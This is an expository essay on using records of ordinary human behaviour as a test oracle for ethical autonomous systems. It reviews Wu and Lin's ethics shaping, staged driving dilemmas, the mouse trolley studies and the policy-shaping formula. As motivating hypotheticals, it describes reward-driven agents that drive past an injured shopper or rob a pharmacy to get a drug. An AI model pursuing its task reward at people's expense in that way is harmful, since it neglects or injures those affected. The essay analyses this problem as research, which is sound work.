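# Learning Ethical Behaviour from Ordinary Human Data and Using It as a Test Oracle

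## What a test oracle is and how ordinary behaviour came to be proposed as one

In software testing, a test oracle is the rule, model or person that decides whether a system's behaviour in a test passes or fails. The rule is easy to write down for a program that sorts numbers, but much harder for ethical behaviour. Suppose a tester tries out a shopping robot in a supermarket. The robot collects the items on its list, takes the shortest way to the checkout, and on the way drives round a person lying injured on the floor. Its designers rewarded it for fetching goods quickly and did not plan for injured people. The tester has to record a pass or a fail without any document that specifies the right answer.

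One proposal is to compare the robot's behaviour with what people do in the same situation. If records of everyday conduct show that nearly everybody stops and the robot did not, the tester counts a fault. The idea goes back to Wu and Lin (2018), who wanted to train machines rather than test them, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The idea depends on the premise that most people behave ethically.

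### Test oracles and the oracle problem

The term "test oracle" dates from work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. They define an oracle as a function that takes a test activity sequence (what the tester did to the system under test and then observed) and returns true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some sequences. A probabilistic test oracle instead returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the behaviour is acceptable. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues call it a bottleneck because tools for generating test inputs have advanced a great deal, but somebody still has to check the results.

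They judge an oracle by comparing it with an ideal one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. For a test activity sequence a, an oracle D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it passes is acceptable. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it passes everything acceptable. An unsound oracle misses faults, as it would if it passed the robot when driving past the injured person was wrong. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms, such as failing the robot for taking an odd but harmless route through the dairy aisle. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, so *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats them as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes lead a tester to the wrong decision.

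Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317, it came from a formal specification. Another 245 derived it from something else, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or records of its runs. In 76, it came from implicit knowledge, for instance that a crash is nearly always a fault. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automated oracle and a human tester has to check the results.

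The supermarket robot has no specification that covers injured people, and it did not crash, so judging its behaviour falls to a human tester or a derived oracle. An oracle made from records of human conduct is a derived one, and it resembles two established techniques. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, runs a program on many inputs and keeps the candidate regularities that no run violated; testers can then check later runs against them. In N-version programming, several implementations of the same software run in parallel and a vote decides which output to use. Both techniques take what usually happens as a guide to what should happen. But Daikon's records come from the program itself, and the N versions are all written to do the same job, whereas records of people in a shopping street cover many different activities and no shopping robots. Even with records from the program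 itself, the Daikon kind of oracle is unsound by Barr and colleagues' definition, and such tools frequently infer incorrect or irrelevant regularities.

### The robot as a learning agent

Wu and Lin used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

A state, written s, is the agent's situation at a given moment: the robot is in the fourth aisle, the milk is in the basket, an injured person lies two metres ahead. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state, such as driving on or stopping to call for help. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. The reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The quantity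 to maximise is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the shopping and loses 1 point for every second it takes. Without discounting, a 60-second run past the injured person earns 40 points, while the same run with a 30-second stop to get help earns 10. Training therefore pushes the robot towards driving past. The tester cannot use the reward function as an oracle either, because it gives the run that ignored the injured person a higher score.

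A human policy has the same form as the robot's policy, but it is estimated from records of what people did. It is written Pr_H(a|s), the probability that a person in state s takes action a. If 90 of 100 recorded shoppers who came upon an injured person stopped, a simple estimate of Pr_H for stopping in that state is 0.9. The tester can compare the robot's behaviour with that figure.

### From a training method to an oracle

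Wu and Lin were concerned with agents whose reward covers only the task. They mention an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug, and one that passes an injured person because it is minimising travel time. In a separate example, the designer of a shopping agent would like to program seeking, fetching and paying without also having to think of elderly customers, lost children and wet floors.

Wu and Lin objected to fixing the problem by writing a reward for every ethical act. They argued that such a list would be laborious to draw up and perhaps impossible to complete, and that hand-written patterns might stop being valid because the right act changes with the situation. They also considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from human demonstrations. That method needs many people to perform the agent's own task. Such data are expensive, are likely to come from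 few people, and may show the task done badly.

They noted that gathering data on people who shop or wander in any commercial district is much easier than watching many people inside one supermarket. They therefore proposed using the ordinary reward to train the agent to shop, and learning only the ethics from ordinary human data, meaning records of people pursuing their own various goals. The resulting method, ethics shaping, adds penalties and rewards where the agent's policy departs from the human policy in certain ways.

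All of this depends on Wu and Lin's majority assumption that "under normal circumstances the majority of humans do behave ethically". Their abstract says instead that the majority of human *behaviour* is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, which is a claim about acts rather than people. A tester needs to know that most people act ethically in the particular state under test, and neither version guarantees this. If shoppers behaved well in 99 situations out of 100 but mostly walked past an injured person in the hundredth, both statements would be true, yet the human policy would give the wrong answer to a tester checking that hundredth situation. The phrase "under normal circumstances" adds to the difficulty, because finding an injured person on a supermarket floor is unusual.

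Wu and Lin narrowed the claim to ethical decisions that do not depend on the agent's goal, such as helping injured people or not hitting animals while driving. They expected these decisions to become clearer with more data, but offered no evidence for the assumption itself. At one point they asked that the data come from ethical human behaviour, which makes the assumption a condition the data must meet. Their experiments could not test the assumption because Wu and Lin generated the human policies from ethical rules they had chosen themselves.

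In 2023, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues took the step from training to testing in one sentence of *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, where they made what they call an initial proposal for a framework to test the ethical decisions of autonomous systems. In their review of related work, under test oracles that rely on human judgment, they wrote that Wu and Lin had used ordinary human data to derive human policies and to help learn ethical behaviours as test oracles. This goes further than the 2018 paper, in which Wu and Lin proposed a training method. They never used the word "oracle" in this sense, and they did not pass or fail any system by comparing it with a human policy. They evaluated their trained agents by counting particular events, such as collisions and injured animals hit.

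Ordinary human data also fits awkwardly under the heading, because most of the other work that Akintunde and colleagues list there involves somebody assessing a machine. In the "Moral Turing Test" of Colin Allen and colleagues, for example, an observer compares a machine's behaviour with that of humans without knowing which is which. In ordinary human data, nobody assesses anything. When a shopper stops for a stranger, the tester reads a moral judgment into the act.

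Other papers classify the method differently. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the standard as the behaviour of an average human, taken from data that "supposedly" reflect ethical considerations. According to the paper, an advantage is that the ethical part hardly depends on the task, and a drawback of learning from datasets is that a regulator must study the data to find out what behaviour is expected. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), places Wu and Lin under "human expert values" and names the designer, developer or researcher as the person whose ethics the agent follows. That description of whose ethics the agent follows fits the experiments, where the researchers wrote the rules. It would not fit the proposal if it were carried out with real records,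 because the ethics would then come from passers-by, who are not experts and whom nobody consulted.

### Other sources of ethical oracles

Ordinary behaviour is one of several candidate oracles. Laws and policies, such as the Highway Code and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, can supply rules. Experts can set the standard, as in Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's Ethical Turing Test, which a system passes if it performs as an ethical expert would. Stakeholders, who are affected by a system or have a say in its use, can provide examples of expected behaviour for a learning algorithm to generalise from. Simulated dilemmas can serve as test cases, where a system passes if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way.

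Recent work has mostly developed these other sources. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) turns 17 principles that recur in published AI guidelines into criteria for generated text, code and images. For "do no harm", the criteria are the entries in a taxonomy of harmful content. The paper still lists the lack of a test oracle as one of the main challenges, partly because an oracle would have to check both the generated content and the message that accompanies it.

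*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stakeholders' preferences to test autonomous systems such as firefighting drones. It combines measurable outcomes, for example fire damage to buildings, with judgements about which of two outcomes a stakeholder would prefer. Human judgements are slow and costly to collect, so a language model makes them instead, using criteria in its prompt. The method assumes that people report their preferences truthfully and that those preferences stay fixed during testing. Records of conduct avoid misreported preferences, since nobody is answering a question, but people often do things that they would not defend if asked.

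The case for ordinary behaviour is strongest for mundane situations. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complained in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026) that much of machine ethics has concentrated on dilemmas whose answer is unclear even to humans. People thinking of putting machines into everyday life have a simpler concern, which is whether a household robot will leave its task to respond to an emergency or stop a child falling down the stairs. Nobody needs a moral theory to know what to do in these cases, but a designer could easily forget to write the rule. A system might learn it from records of everyday behaviour, if they include enough emergencies.

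### What would have to be true

To use ordinary behaviour as a test oracle, one must first be able to estimate the human policy. In the supermarket case, this requires records of enough people who met an injured person and a way to decide which recorded situations count as the same state as the robot's. Estimating the policy is a statistical problem and requires no view on ethics.

Even an accurate estimate of the human policy does not give reliable verdicts, because the policy is a distribution over actions, while a tester usually sees the robot do one thing and has to pass or fail it. If 90 people in 100 stop and 10 walk on, a robot that drives on has done what some people do. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents built on language models. The same request may properly lead to different responses on different runs, so a check has to allow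 legitimate variation and still catch real failures.

The verdicts could be perfectly consistent and based on an exact estimate without being ethically right. If most people walk past, the oracle would still pass the robot for driving past. Dennis and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume moral problems have a given correct output, particularly across individuals and cultures. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, go further and argue that attempts to benchmark ethics for AI systems fail now and will continue to fail. If they are right, comparing a machine with the human policy could at most establish that it behaves as people do. A tester could still use that result, but would need some other reason to call the behaviour ethical.

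## Which records of human conduct are used

Checking whether a machine behaves as people do requires records of what people did. In Wu and Lin's scheme, each record pairs a situation with the action a person took in it. The people need to have different aims, because if everybody in the data were hurrying to catch a train, pushing past others would look like a norm.

Researchers who want machines to learn good conduct from people have used everyday behaviour, choices in staged dilemmas, ratings of a machine's behaviour and written stories. Of these, only everyday behaviour fits Wu and Lin's description of ordinary human data.

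### Everyday behaviour

Naturalistic driving recordings are the closest real example. Researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors that record the road, the driver, speed, braking, steering and the distance to other vehicles during months of ordinary driving. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed about 100 cars around Washington, D.C., in the early 2000s while their drivers commuted and ran errands, with no assigned tasks.

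Such recordings contain many small ethical decisions. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) counts any decision that risks harm to a person or an animal as an ethical one, including whether and when to overtake a cyclist. Commuters often overtake cyclists, so with enough recordings a tester could work out how much room drivers usually leave and compare that with the room an automated car leaves.

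Emergencies are much rarer. The 100-Car study covered about two million miles of driving and recorded fewer than a hundred crashes, most of them minor. Situations in which a driver cannot avoid a collision but can choose what to hit are rarer still, and recordings of a hundred cars, or a thousand, may not contain any. Sütfeld and colleagues expect such situations to matter for automated vehicles because the same software may run in millions of cars, making an event that is very unlikely for one car likely somewhere in the fleet.

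The same problem arises in the supermarket. Suppose 2,000 people visit each day and one of them collapses there each year. A year of camera footage would show 730,000 visits and perhaps twelve shoppers who came upon the injured person. If nine of the twelve stopped, the simple estimate of Pr_H for stopping would be 0.75. If two of them had decided differently, it could have been 0.58 or 0.92. The twelve also saw one another, and those who arrived after somebody had stopped had less reason to stop.

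More footage would help with the small numbers, but the drivers in the emergencies would still not be typical. Attentive drivers avoid many emergencies by braking early, so inattentive drivers are over-represented in recordings of close calls. Drivers in close calls also have only a fraction of a second to act, and Sütfeld and colleagues point out that people usually do not blame a driver for a bad decision made in those conditions. If a swerve was a reflex, the tester can learn little from it about what the driver thought was right.

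Recordings of behaviour also leave out the reasons for it. A driver who passes a stranded motorist produces the same entry in the data whether they did not notice, had already phoned for help, or did not care.

### Staged dilemmas

Since dilemmas are rare in everyday life, some researchers stage them. Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people, aged 18 to 60, in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and participants used the arrow keys to choose which to hit, though sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in one set of nine trials and one second in another.

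The researchers pooled the choices and fitted a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a single number, v. The probability that a participant drives in the left lane, and so hits whatever is there, is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), with X = v_right − v_left + lane terms

where the lane terms allow for a preference for one lane and for a tendency to stay in the lane where the car started. With four seconds to decide, the fitted value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so leaving the lane terms aside, the model predicts that participants would save the boy in 65.5% of such choices.

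The model correctly predicted 91.6% of choices on trials not used to fit it when participants had four seconds, and 80.8% when they had one second. It did slightly better than a model that used a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs and so had too many parameters for the data.

Nearly all of the model's high accuracy came from predicting that participants would rather hit an object than an animal, and an animal rather than a person, which most people would expect without an experiment. A simpler model that gave one value to each of five categories (an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) still predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices. There was very little data on the harder comparisons, because the 909 trials at each speed were spread over 153 pairs, or about six trials per pair. For a four-second choice between a man and a woman, the full model gave a 41.8% chance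 that participants would sacrifice the man, but they sacrificed him in four of the five trials with that pair.

The researchers also excluded three participants whose choices were the opposite of the model's prediction in more than half their trials. These participants may have confused the controls. But if they had unusual values, excluding them hid disagreement that a tester would want to know about.

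Participants also made more mistakes under time pressure. When one lane was empty, they still hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of the four-second trials and 12.0% of the one-second trials. The researchers treated these collisions as slips and concluded that an algorithm's decision can be much better than a human's when there is very little time. They also want the models behind such algorithms to be based on human decisions in comparable situations, which is consistent with that conclusion if the models learn from people who had time to think. If testers used split-second reactions as the standard, it would include these slips.

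Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether the virtual reality was necessary in a follow-up paper, *How does the method change what we measure*. They ran one study with 85 participants and another with 93, mostly students in their early twenties. They varied whether people saw a rendered scene or a text description, whether they used a headset or a desktop screen, and how long they had to choose. The choices were much the same across these conditions. The clearest exceptions were that severe time pressure weakened the preference for sparing younger people, and that in the second study elderly people were spared more often when shown in a rendered scene than when described in text. These results give some support for using cheap surveys of traffic dilemmas, such as the Moral Machine, which shows people simple drawings in a web browser.

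Across the conditions, participants saved women in about 60% of cases, children in about 90% and elderly people in about 10%. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry had ruled out considering the age or gender of potential victims. An oracle built from these choices would therefore report a fault in a car that followed the commission's rule.

Researchers can stage as many rare dilemmas as they want, but they fix the options in advance. Participants in the 2017 experiment could not brake, which most drivers would try first, and they knew that nobody would be hurt.

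### Ratings of the machine

Researchers can have people interact with a machine and rate its behaviour, instead of recording what people do in its place. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students used a keyboard to control a pedestrian at a simulated crossing while a car trained by reinforcement learning drove through. The car's reward had one term each for speed, closeness to its destination and smooth steering. After each of 50 trials, the student rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering on a scale from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe).

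The researchers had trained 125 versions of the car in advance, with five settings for each of the three reward terms. A student's ratings determined which version came next, so the car seemed to adjust to the feedback. Over the first ten trials, the median rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66, a statistically significant improvement but still on the unsafe side of the scale. The procedure restarted from the original car every ten trials. Ratings rose significantly within the first two of the five rounds but not within the last three. When a human drove the car, the median rating was 1.67. The gap was partly because the researchers had only partly trained the automated versions.

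This method can evaluate behaviour that has no human precedent, since the students judged what the car did. But they judged only the aspects the researchers asked about, and two students could mean different things by the same number. The method also needs people to rate each new version of the machine, so using it as a test oracle comes close to having human testers check the results, which a human policy is supposed to make unnecessary.

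The experiment also recorded how the students moved. The researchers did not find that students who rated the car as safe walked more confidently in front of it. Many stopped or lingered at the crossing, perhaps to watch the car.

### Stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 that machines could learn values from stories. In their method, crowd workers each write a short, simply worded account of a familiar episode, such as collecting a prescription from a pharmacy. Software groups the sentences that describe the same event, then uses the usual order of events to identify acceptable sequences for the episode. An agent rewarded only for getting the drug quickly might learn to steal it, but one that is also rewarded for following one of these sequences learns to wait its turn and pay.

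Stories have two advantages over recordings. A researcher can ask for a hundred stories about finding an injured person in a supermarket and have them within days, without waiting for someone to be injured. Writers also explain why people act as they do, which a camera cannot record.

However, the stories record how people think an episode should go, or how it usually goes in stories. Few writers would have their main character walk past the injured person and keep shopping, even if some real shoppers would. If the character stopped in 98 of 100 stories, setting Pr_H for stopping at 0.98 would be a mistake. Writers also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, which may include the rules that a machine's designer forgot.

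### Whether people do what they say

Ratings and stories rely on what people say, and staged dilemmas rely on what they do when nothing is at stake. To use any of them in place of real conduct, a tester has to assume that people would act the same way in a real situation. Psychologists know relatively little about whether they would. *Is ETHICS about ethics* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) cites a review of more than 1,200 papers on the psychology of morality, which concluded that the field has had far more success studying how people think about morality than how they behave.

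Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested the assumption directly. They brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. When a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In fact the machine gave no shocks, but only a handful of students were certain of that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

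34% of the students who read the description said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those facing real mice did not press it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). A human policy estimated from the written answers would therefore have put the probability of pressing the button at 0.66, rather than the 0.84 observed with real mice.

The researchers also tested whether students' ratings of ten hypothetical cases, in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save more, predicted their choice. Students who rated the sacrifice as more acceptable had greater odds of pressing the button in the written mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, p = 0.03). With the real mice, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35, p = 0.41). The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed the button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable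 they felt. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

Critics accepted that people had behaved differently with real mice but disputed this second conclusion. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the researchers had never tested whether the two links differed. They ran that test and found no significant difference (p = 0.32), though the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted each student's rating of refusing the sacrifice from the rating of making it. The resulting score came closer to predicting the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077). They also argued that trolley dilemmas are best used to study mental processes, and that researchers misunderstand these dilemmas if they expect them to stand in for real emergencies.

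In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study could not show whether the links differed. They objected to the subtraction, partly because it gives the same score to someone who approves of both options and someone who approves of neither. They maintained that any link with real behaviour was small, and called for larger replications by other laboratories.

Later experiments did find a link. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, by Bostyn's group, replaced the mice with people. Its 794 participants had to decide whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or redirect it to a third person. This time the shocks were real. The paper reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted behaviour moderately well, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

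Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain as the stakes. He asked 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier to decide which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. Their earlier answers predicted their new choices to a statistically significant degree. So the strong reading of the mouse study, that hypothetical answers don't predict conduct at all, looks wrong.

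This kind of link is not enough for an oracle. It means that people who approve more of sacrifice in theory are somewhat more likely to make one in practice, but a tester needs to know what share of people take each action. Written answers can give the wrong share even when the link is strong. If every student had been 18 percentage points more willing to press the button in reality than their written answers suggested, those answers would still have ranked the students perfectly by willingness but understated the share who would press it.

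The tester also cannot correct for the gap between hypothetical and real choices by adding a fixed amount. In the mouse experiment, people were more willing to cause harm that reduced the total harm when the choice was real. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were also more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real. Most people would call the first shift defensible and the second one bad, but an oracle based on conduct would accept both.

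The gap between text and virtual reality also depends on the dilemma. *Virtual Morality* (Francis and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. According to Sütfeld and colleagues, about 10% chose to push in the text version and up to 70% in virtual reality. The gap was far smaller in the traffic dilemmas, where no option involves pushing anybody. Evidence that text surveys work for one kind of decision therefore does not show that they work for another.

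In the experiment with human volunteers, each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Some explained that two people suffering together at least have each other, and others that they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Video would have shown the same setting both times, so anyone estimating Pr_H(a|s) from it would need to include in the state who had already received a shock. Otherwise, they would mistake a concern for fairness for indecision.

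For the supermarket robot, footage of ordinary shoppers could supply reliable figures for queueing, giving way and keeping a distance from children, but it would include too few injured people to show much about how shoppers respond to them. Stories and surveys could show which responses people consider decent, such as calling a member of staff, and ratings could show whether customers mind the way the robot responds. None of these sources would show how many people actually stop for an injured person. To measure that, someone would have to stage the emergency in front of shoppers who believe it is real.

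## Estimating a human policy from recorded actions

Suppose a supermarket's cameras recorded ten shoppers who each came upon an injured person without seeing how the others responded. Six called a member of staff and four knelt to help. The frequency estimate of Pr_H is the share of people who took each action, so it is 0.6 for calling staff and 0.4 for kneeling to help.

Wu and Lin used a different formula, from *Policy Shaping* (2013) by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues. With Wu and Lin's settings, it gives 99.7% for calling staff and 0.3% for kneeling. A tester who relied on those figures would conclude that hardly anybody kneels, although four of the ten shoppers did.

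### A formula for right and wrong labels

Griffith and colleagues wanted to let people without programming skills train a game-playing agent. A person watches the agent and may label each action "right" or "wrong". Griffith and colleagues used these labels as evidence about which action is best, whereas most earlier methods turned them into extra rewards, a technique called reward shaping.

Δ(s,a) is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action a in a state s. C is the probability that a label is correct, which is 1 for a perfect teacher and 0.5 for one who labels at random.

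Suppose C is 0.8 and an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong" one, so that Δ = 2. If the action is good, the probability of getting those labels in that order is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If it is bad, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The first number is 16 times the second, so somebody who started with even odds should now believe with probability 16/17, or 94%, that the action is good. In general,

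Pr(a is good) = C^Δ(s,a) / (C^Δ(s,a) + (1 − C)^Δ(s,a))

This version judges each action separately and can find several of them good. Griffith and colleagues then assumed that exactly one action in each state is best, which makes "right" labels for other actions count against a. The result is the formula that Wu and Lin adopted:

Pr_H(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over the other actions j)

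The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each action by its total over all actions gives probabilities that add up to 1.

The formula requires a single best action and a teacher who knows it and gives wrong labels only by accident. These errors must be independent, meaning that one wrong label does not make another more likely.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A program simulated the teacher, using the best action marked beforehand for each state and giving labels at a chosen rate with a chosen share of errors. Where a state had several best actions, the researchers took 10 points off all but one of them, because they had assumed that each state has only one.

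They also tried the formula with wrong values of C. When 80% of labels were correct but the formula used C = 0.55, the agent learned little faster than it did without a teacher. Using C = 1 sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warned that too high a value can in general lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. The agent was also learning from the game's score, whereas a tester who compares a robot with the human policy has no such second source of information.

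Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the method with real people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They showed 26 volunteers videos of Pac-Man games and asked them to press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and used the version of the formula that judges each action separately. For comparison, a simulated teacher labelled the same actions according to one winning strategy.

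Agents learned better from the volunteers than from the simulated teacher. On one board, they averaged 462 points over their first 1,000 games with the volunteers' labels, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with none. On the other board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher had marked good moves as bad when they were not part of its own strategy, whereas people could recognise several ways of winning. The assumption of a single best action therefore hurt performance even in Pac-Man.

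Cederborg and colleagues also doubted that errors are independent, since a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge the same action again.

### Actions as votes

Ordinary human data has no labels, so Wu and Lin counted each recorded action as one "right" label, reasoning that people usually prefer what they do to the alternatives. These labels differ from those in Griffith's work, where a teacher judges someone else's action against a known goal. Here, a shopper who turns left to fetch bread adds a "right" label for turning left.

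The records also don't label any actions as wrong. To make up for this, Wu and Lin subtracted the average count in each state from the count for each action. If calling staff and kneeling are the only two actions, their average count is 5, so calling staff gets +1 and kneeling gets −1. The negative score makes kneeling look wrong, even though four people chose it.

In fact, the subtraction has no effect on the result. Wu and Lin's paper does not contain the calculation that shows this, but it needs only a little algebra. Let T be the total of Δ over all the actions in a state. The sum over the other actions is then T − Δ(s,a), and the right-hand side of the formula becomes

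C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^(T − Δ(s,a)) = (1 − C)^T · (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s,a)

The factor (1 − C)^T is the same for every action, so dividing by the total cancels it and leaves each action with the weight (C/(1−C))^Δ. Subtracting the same number from every Δ divides all the weights by the same amount, which cancels too.

Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so C/(1−C) is 19, and each additional person who takes an action multiplies its weight by 19. Two more people called staff than knelt, so calling staff has 19² = 361 times the weight of kneeling. Dividing each weight by their total gives calling staff a probability of 361/362, or 99.7%, and kneeling 0.3%.

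The same calculation for other groups of shoppers shows how differently the two estimates behave:

| Called staff | Knelt | Frequency estimate for calling staff | Formula with C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | over 99.9999% |
| 501 | 499 | 50.1% | 99.7% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 50% |

The formula depends only on the difference between the counts, so a split of 501 to 499 gives the same answer as six to four, 99.7%. If one of the 501 had acted differently, the answer would have been 50%. With the frequency estimate, more data only makes the figure more precise. The margin of error around 60% is roughly 30 percentage points with ten people, 10 with a hundred and 3 with a thousand.

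Lowering C does not solve the problem. With C = 0.6, a six-to-four split becomes 69%, which looks more reasonable, but a sixty-to-forty split becomes 99.97%.

The formula gives these extreme answers because it was designed to calculate how likely an action is to be the single best one, given many unreliable votes. If there is one best action and each vote is more likely than not to be right, a hundred votes split sixty to forty make it nearly certain which action is best. A tester who wants to know how many people kneel needs the frequency of kneeling in the recorded actions.

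Setting C above 0.5 also builds the majority assumption into the estimate, so the most common action always comes out as the best one. If six of the ten shoppers had walked past and four had helped, the formula would have given 99.7% for walking past. If shoppers copy one another, their votes are also not independent.

The data can be inconsistent with the chosen value of C. If people picked the better of two actions 95% of the time, about one in a thousand groups of ten would split six to four. A tester who saw such a split should suspect that C is too high or that there is no single best action.

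### Several acceptable actions

Calling staff and kneeling beside the injured person are both decent responses, and a shopper might reasonably choose either. The formula can favour only one, so a robot that knelt would appear to be doing something almost no human does. If the tester treated that as a fault, it would be a false alarm.

The problem is worse when there are many ways to help and only one way not to. Suppose thirteen shoppers find the injured person. Three call staff, three phone for an ambulance, three kneel down and four walk on. Nine of the thirteen (69%) helped, but walking on is the most common single action, so the formula with C = 0.95 gives it a probability of 86%.

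If the tester grouped the three kinds of help into one action, the formula would give helping a probability close to 1. Its result therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the actions, which has nothing to do with ethics. The frequency estimate is safer because the tester can add the shares for the three kinds of help and get the same 69% as if they had been grouped from the start.

The same problem affects Wu and Lin's own simulations. In one, people wander at random through a room with babies on the floor, and avoid stepping on a quiet baby with probability 0.95. Suppose 300 of them pass through a square with a quiet baby on one side and free squares on the other three. They might take the free directions 98, 95 and 92 times and step on the baby 15 times. The three free directions are equally good, but the formula would make the first 19³, or 6,859, times as probable as the second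 because three more people happened to take it.

Going back to the version that judges each action separately would not help much. Without any "wrong" labels, if a single shopper walks on, that version gives walking on a 95% chance of being good. Subtracting the average does change the result in this version, but it makes an action look bad just for being less popular than average. For the original ten shoppers, it gives calling staff a 95% chance of being good and kneeling a 5% chance.

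### States with few or no records

If nobody has ever been in a state, every count is zero and the formula gives all actions the same probability, such as 25% each when there are four. A tester could mistake this for evidence that people have no preference, when there is no evidence at all. The frequency estimate would be zero divided by zero, which at least shows that data is missing. The test oracle should return no verdict for such a state.

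Such gaps are common because the number of states grows very quickly. Griffith and colleagues counted 33,360 states when they enlarged their Frogger board to six by six squares with four cars. Recording ten moves in each state would take at least 333,600 moves, and many more in practice because players visit some states much more often than others. A real supermarket has far more states if the exact position of every trolley counts.

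The tester can reduce the number of states by merging some of them. Ignoring which aisle the robot is in, for instance, is harmless for most purposes. But if the tester merges "a person is lying injured on the floor" with "a person is on the floor, reaching for a tin on the bottom shelf", the human policy will mostly reflect the second situation, and driving around the person will be the recommended action even when the person is injured.

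Imitation learning leaves this merging to a neural network. The network takes a description of the state and returns a probability for each action. During training, software adjusts the network so that the actions in the records become as probable as possible. For the ten shoppers, this means maximising

6 ln p + 4 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of calling staff. The maximum is at p = 0.6, so a sufficiently flexible network reproduces the frequency estimate in states with many records. In states without any, its answer comes from the recorded states that it treats as similar.

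Estimating a human policy from recorded actions works well with enough data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), by Oh and Gobet, describes networks that other researchers trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of 4-in-a-row. Comparison with these networks exposed systematic failures in an established model of how people plan their moves. Nobody has a dataset of that size on shoppers meeting injured strangers, so a network for the supermarket would have to generalise from other kinds of situation.

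### Models trained to predict human choices

Some researchers have started from a large language model, which has already learned a great deal about people from text. The best-known result is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset that contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. They trained the model only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so it learned to predict what people did rather than the instructions they had read.

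The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56, and the original Llama 0.58. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice, and 0.58 to about 56%.

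Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar game retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a set of logic puzzles, a kind of task the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. They also tested Centaur on choices from the Moral Machine and reported that it predicted them well.

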